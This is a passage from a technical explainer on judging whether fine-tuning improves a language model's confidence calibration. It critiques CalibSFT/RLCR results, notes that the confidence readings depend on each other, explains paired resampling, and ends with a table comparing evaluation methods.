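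In the group that saw cautious probabilities, the reliability term improved from 0.063 to 0.041. Resolution rose by 0.010, but not clearly more than in the other groups. The researchers then recalibrated each person's judgments separately for each phase. This removes any gain that comes from making all judgments more cautious, so any remaining gain would have to come from assigning confidence to the right cells. Very little gain remained, and no more than in the other groups, so people had learned to be more cautious overall but not which cells were difficult.

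The comparison groups matter as much as the recalibration. A fine-tuning study could include a version of the model given the same amount of training on other data, so that changes that any further training would cause aren't attributed to the method.

### Does trained confidence show up in other readings?

If tuning improved a model's judgment of its own answers, the improvement might appear in more than the confidence value it learned to state. Wang and colleagues' extra training stage, CalibSFT, allows a partial test of this. They introduced it because reasoning models keep stating the same few high confidence values, and reinforcement learning can only reward values that the model tries.

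CalibSFT samples 50 responses to each training question and gives each response a target confidence. The target is the average of the model's success rate on the question and the response's own score, which is 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong. If the model solves a question 60% of the time, its correct responses get a target of 0.80 and its wrong ones 0.30. The training set contains equal numbers of examples at 100 confidence values. The model learns the confidence from all the examples, but learns the reasoning and the answer only from those with correct responses.

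The clearest comparison is between RLCR with and without CalibSFT as a first stage. Wang and colleagues average results over eight mathematics benchmarks and eight sets of general questions, and report three readings of confidence.

| Reading | ECE, mathematics | AUROC, mathematics | ECE, general | AUROC, general |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.145 → 0.086 | 0.824 → 0.863 | 0.312 → 0.182 | 0.694 → 0.713 |
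| "Token probability" | 0.150 → 0.101 | 0.836 → 0.877 | 0.305 → 0.193 | 0.697 → 0.715 |
| "Self-consistency" | 0.176 → 0.097 | 0.854 → 0.876 | 0.305 → 0.182 | 0.708 → 0.725 |

In the stated-confidence results, accuracy rose by less than two points in both groups of benchmarks, which could explain about 0.02 of each fall in ECE. Most of the improvement must therefore come from changes in the confidence values, and the higher AUROC suggests that fine-tuning did more than rescale them. Wang and colleagues conclude that the benefit carries over to other ways of estimating confidence.

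But neither of the other readings is independent of stated confidence. The token reading uses the probabilities of the digits in the confidence number, not those of the answer. After the model writes "0.", the researchers average the values for the possible next digits, weighted by their probabilities. If the model gives 60% to an 8 and 40% to a 9, the reading is 0.6 × 0.85 + 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.89. This is essentially the number the model was about to state, with less noise from sampling and rounding.

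The paper's self-consistency reading takes the most common answer among several samples and averages the confidence the model stated in the samples that gave it. This differs from the share of samples that agree. If three of four samples agree and state 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, the reading is 0.80, but the share that agree is 0.75. All three rows of the table therefore rely on stated confidence, which is the behaviour that CalibSFT trained.

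The experiment with different confidence formats has a similar limitation. CalibSFT improved ECE and AUROC when the model expressed its confidence as probabilities, whole numbers from 0 to 9, or the words "low", "medium" and "high". But the researchers trained a separate model for each format. To show that the improvement extends beyond the trained format, they would have to train a model on one format and test it on another.

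A better test would measure P(True) or sampling agreement in the same models. The researchers already had 4 to 32 samples per question, so they could have computed agreement without running the models again, although four samples give a coarse and biased estimate. The probability of the answer's own tokens would be less useful here, because these models reason before answering. If agreement and P(True) stayed the same, that would mean the model had learned to report its confidence better without any wider change in how it answers. The trained confidence could still be useful in that case.

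CalibSFT without reinforcement learning afterwards shows how a broad reduction in confidence can be mistaken for better judgment if a model is tested only on hard questions. On the general questions, ECE fell from 0.469 to 0.255 while accuracy rose by one point, but AUROC also fell, from 0.657 to 0.612. On GSM8K, where the model was right about 94% of the time before and after, ECE rose from 0.034 to 0.306. Overconfidence can't explain an error that large in a model that is so rarely wrong, so the model must have become severely underconfident.

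### Ruling out chance

Both versions of a model usually answer the same questions, and a good test uses this pairing. In paired resampling, the researcher draws questions at random with replacement, keeps both versions' results for each question together, and recomputes the difference in the calibration score. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the differences gives a 95% confidence interval for the difference. If a question has several sampled answers, they should stay together too.

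Pairing helps because both versions tend to miss the same questions. The difference between 60% and 76% accuracy on 1,000 questions has a standard error of 2.1 points if the two sets of questions are independent. If the tuned model is right on every question the base model got right, pairing cuts this to 1.2 points. Pairing helps less with calibration scores if tuning changes which answers are wrong. In the worked example, the fall in ECE from 0.15 to 0.11 has a standard error of about 0.02 without pairing, so 1,000 questions are barely enough to establish it.

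Resampling makes the upward bias in ECE somewhat worse, because repeated questions add chance variation. Each version therefore also needs its own simulated finite-sample floor. With one bin per value, the floor in the example is about 0.014 before tuning and 0.011 after, far below the measured scores.

A similar simulation can test whether the curve changed. The researcher pools both versions' answers to estimate one shared curve, draws new grades for each version from that curve, and computes the difference in fixed-mix ECE. If repeated simulations often produce a difference as large as the observed one, the observed difference is not good evidence that the curve changed. Using the same random number for both versions on each question is a simple way to imitate the overlap in their mistakes, but it assumes the overlap is as strong as possible.

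None of this accounts for variation between training runs. Wang and colleagues repeated RLCR with three random seeds. On mathematics, the standard deviation of AUROC was 0.004 without CalibSFT and 0.002 with it. The two averages differed by 0.042. Most published before-and-after comparisons involve a single tuned model, so they are better evidence about that model than about the training method.

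### Choosing a comparison

All the comparisons below assume the same questions, prompt wording and grading rule for both versions, unless the table says otherwise.

| Comparison | What it holds fixed | What it can show | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw ECE | Only the test conditions | How far off confidence is for users on this task | Accuracy, the confidence mix and the bins all move it |
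| Accuracy at each confidence level, or fixed-mix ECE | Confidence mix | Whether the calibration curve changed | Rare confidence values get noisy estimates, and wide bins hide changes in the mix |
| CKCE | The mix, in theory | Whether the calibration curve changed | Regularization shrinks gaps that few answers support |
| Brier score, split into three terms | Only the test conditions | How much of a change comes from calibration, separation or accuracy | Reliability depends on the mix, and resolution on the mix and accuracy |
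| AUROC | Scale of the confidence values | Whether confidence separates right from wrong answers better | It misses overconfidence and changes with difficulty and the mix |
| Temperature refitted for each version | Chosen options and accuracy | Whether tuning only sharpened the probabilities | One number may fit badly, and then the fitted value depends on the mix |
| Questions that both versions answer about equally well | Overall accuracy | Whether confidence changed without a gain in accuracy | The versions may be right on different questions, and the result may not apply to other tasks |
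| Weighting or selecting by right and wrong answers | Share of right answers | How confidence would score if accuracy changed and confidence didn't adjust | It can make a perfectly calibrated model look miscalibrated |
| Both versions score the same answers | Answers and their grades | Whether tuning changed the confidence given to an answer | A version may never give some of those answers itself |
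| Several independent readings | Model version and question | Whether a gain extends beyond the trained confidence number | Readings built from the same number agree automatically |
| People regrade a sample from each version | Grading standard | Whether grading errors caused the change | Small samples leave the error rates uncertain, especially at each confidence level |
| Paired resampling of questions | Set of questions and the pairing of results | Whether the difference is larger than chance would produce | It leaves the bias in ECE and ignores variation between training runs |
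| Simulated floor | Each version's confidence values | How much ECE a perfectly calibrated model would get by chance | Subtracting it from the score overcorrects when the real error is large |
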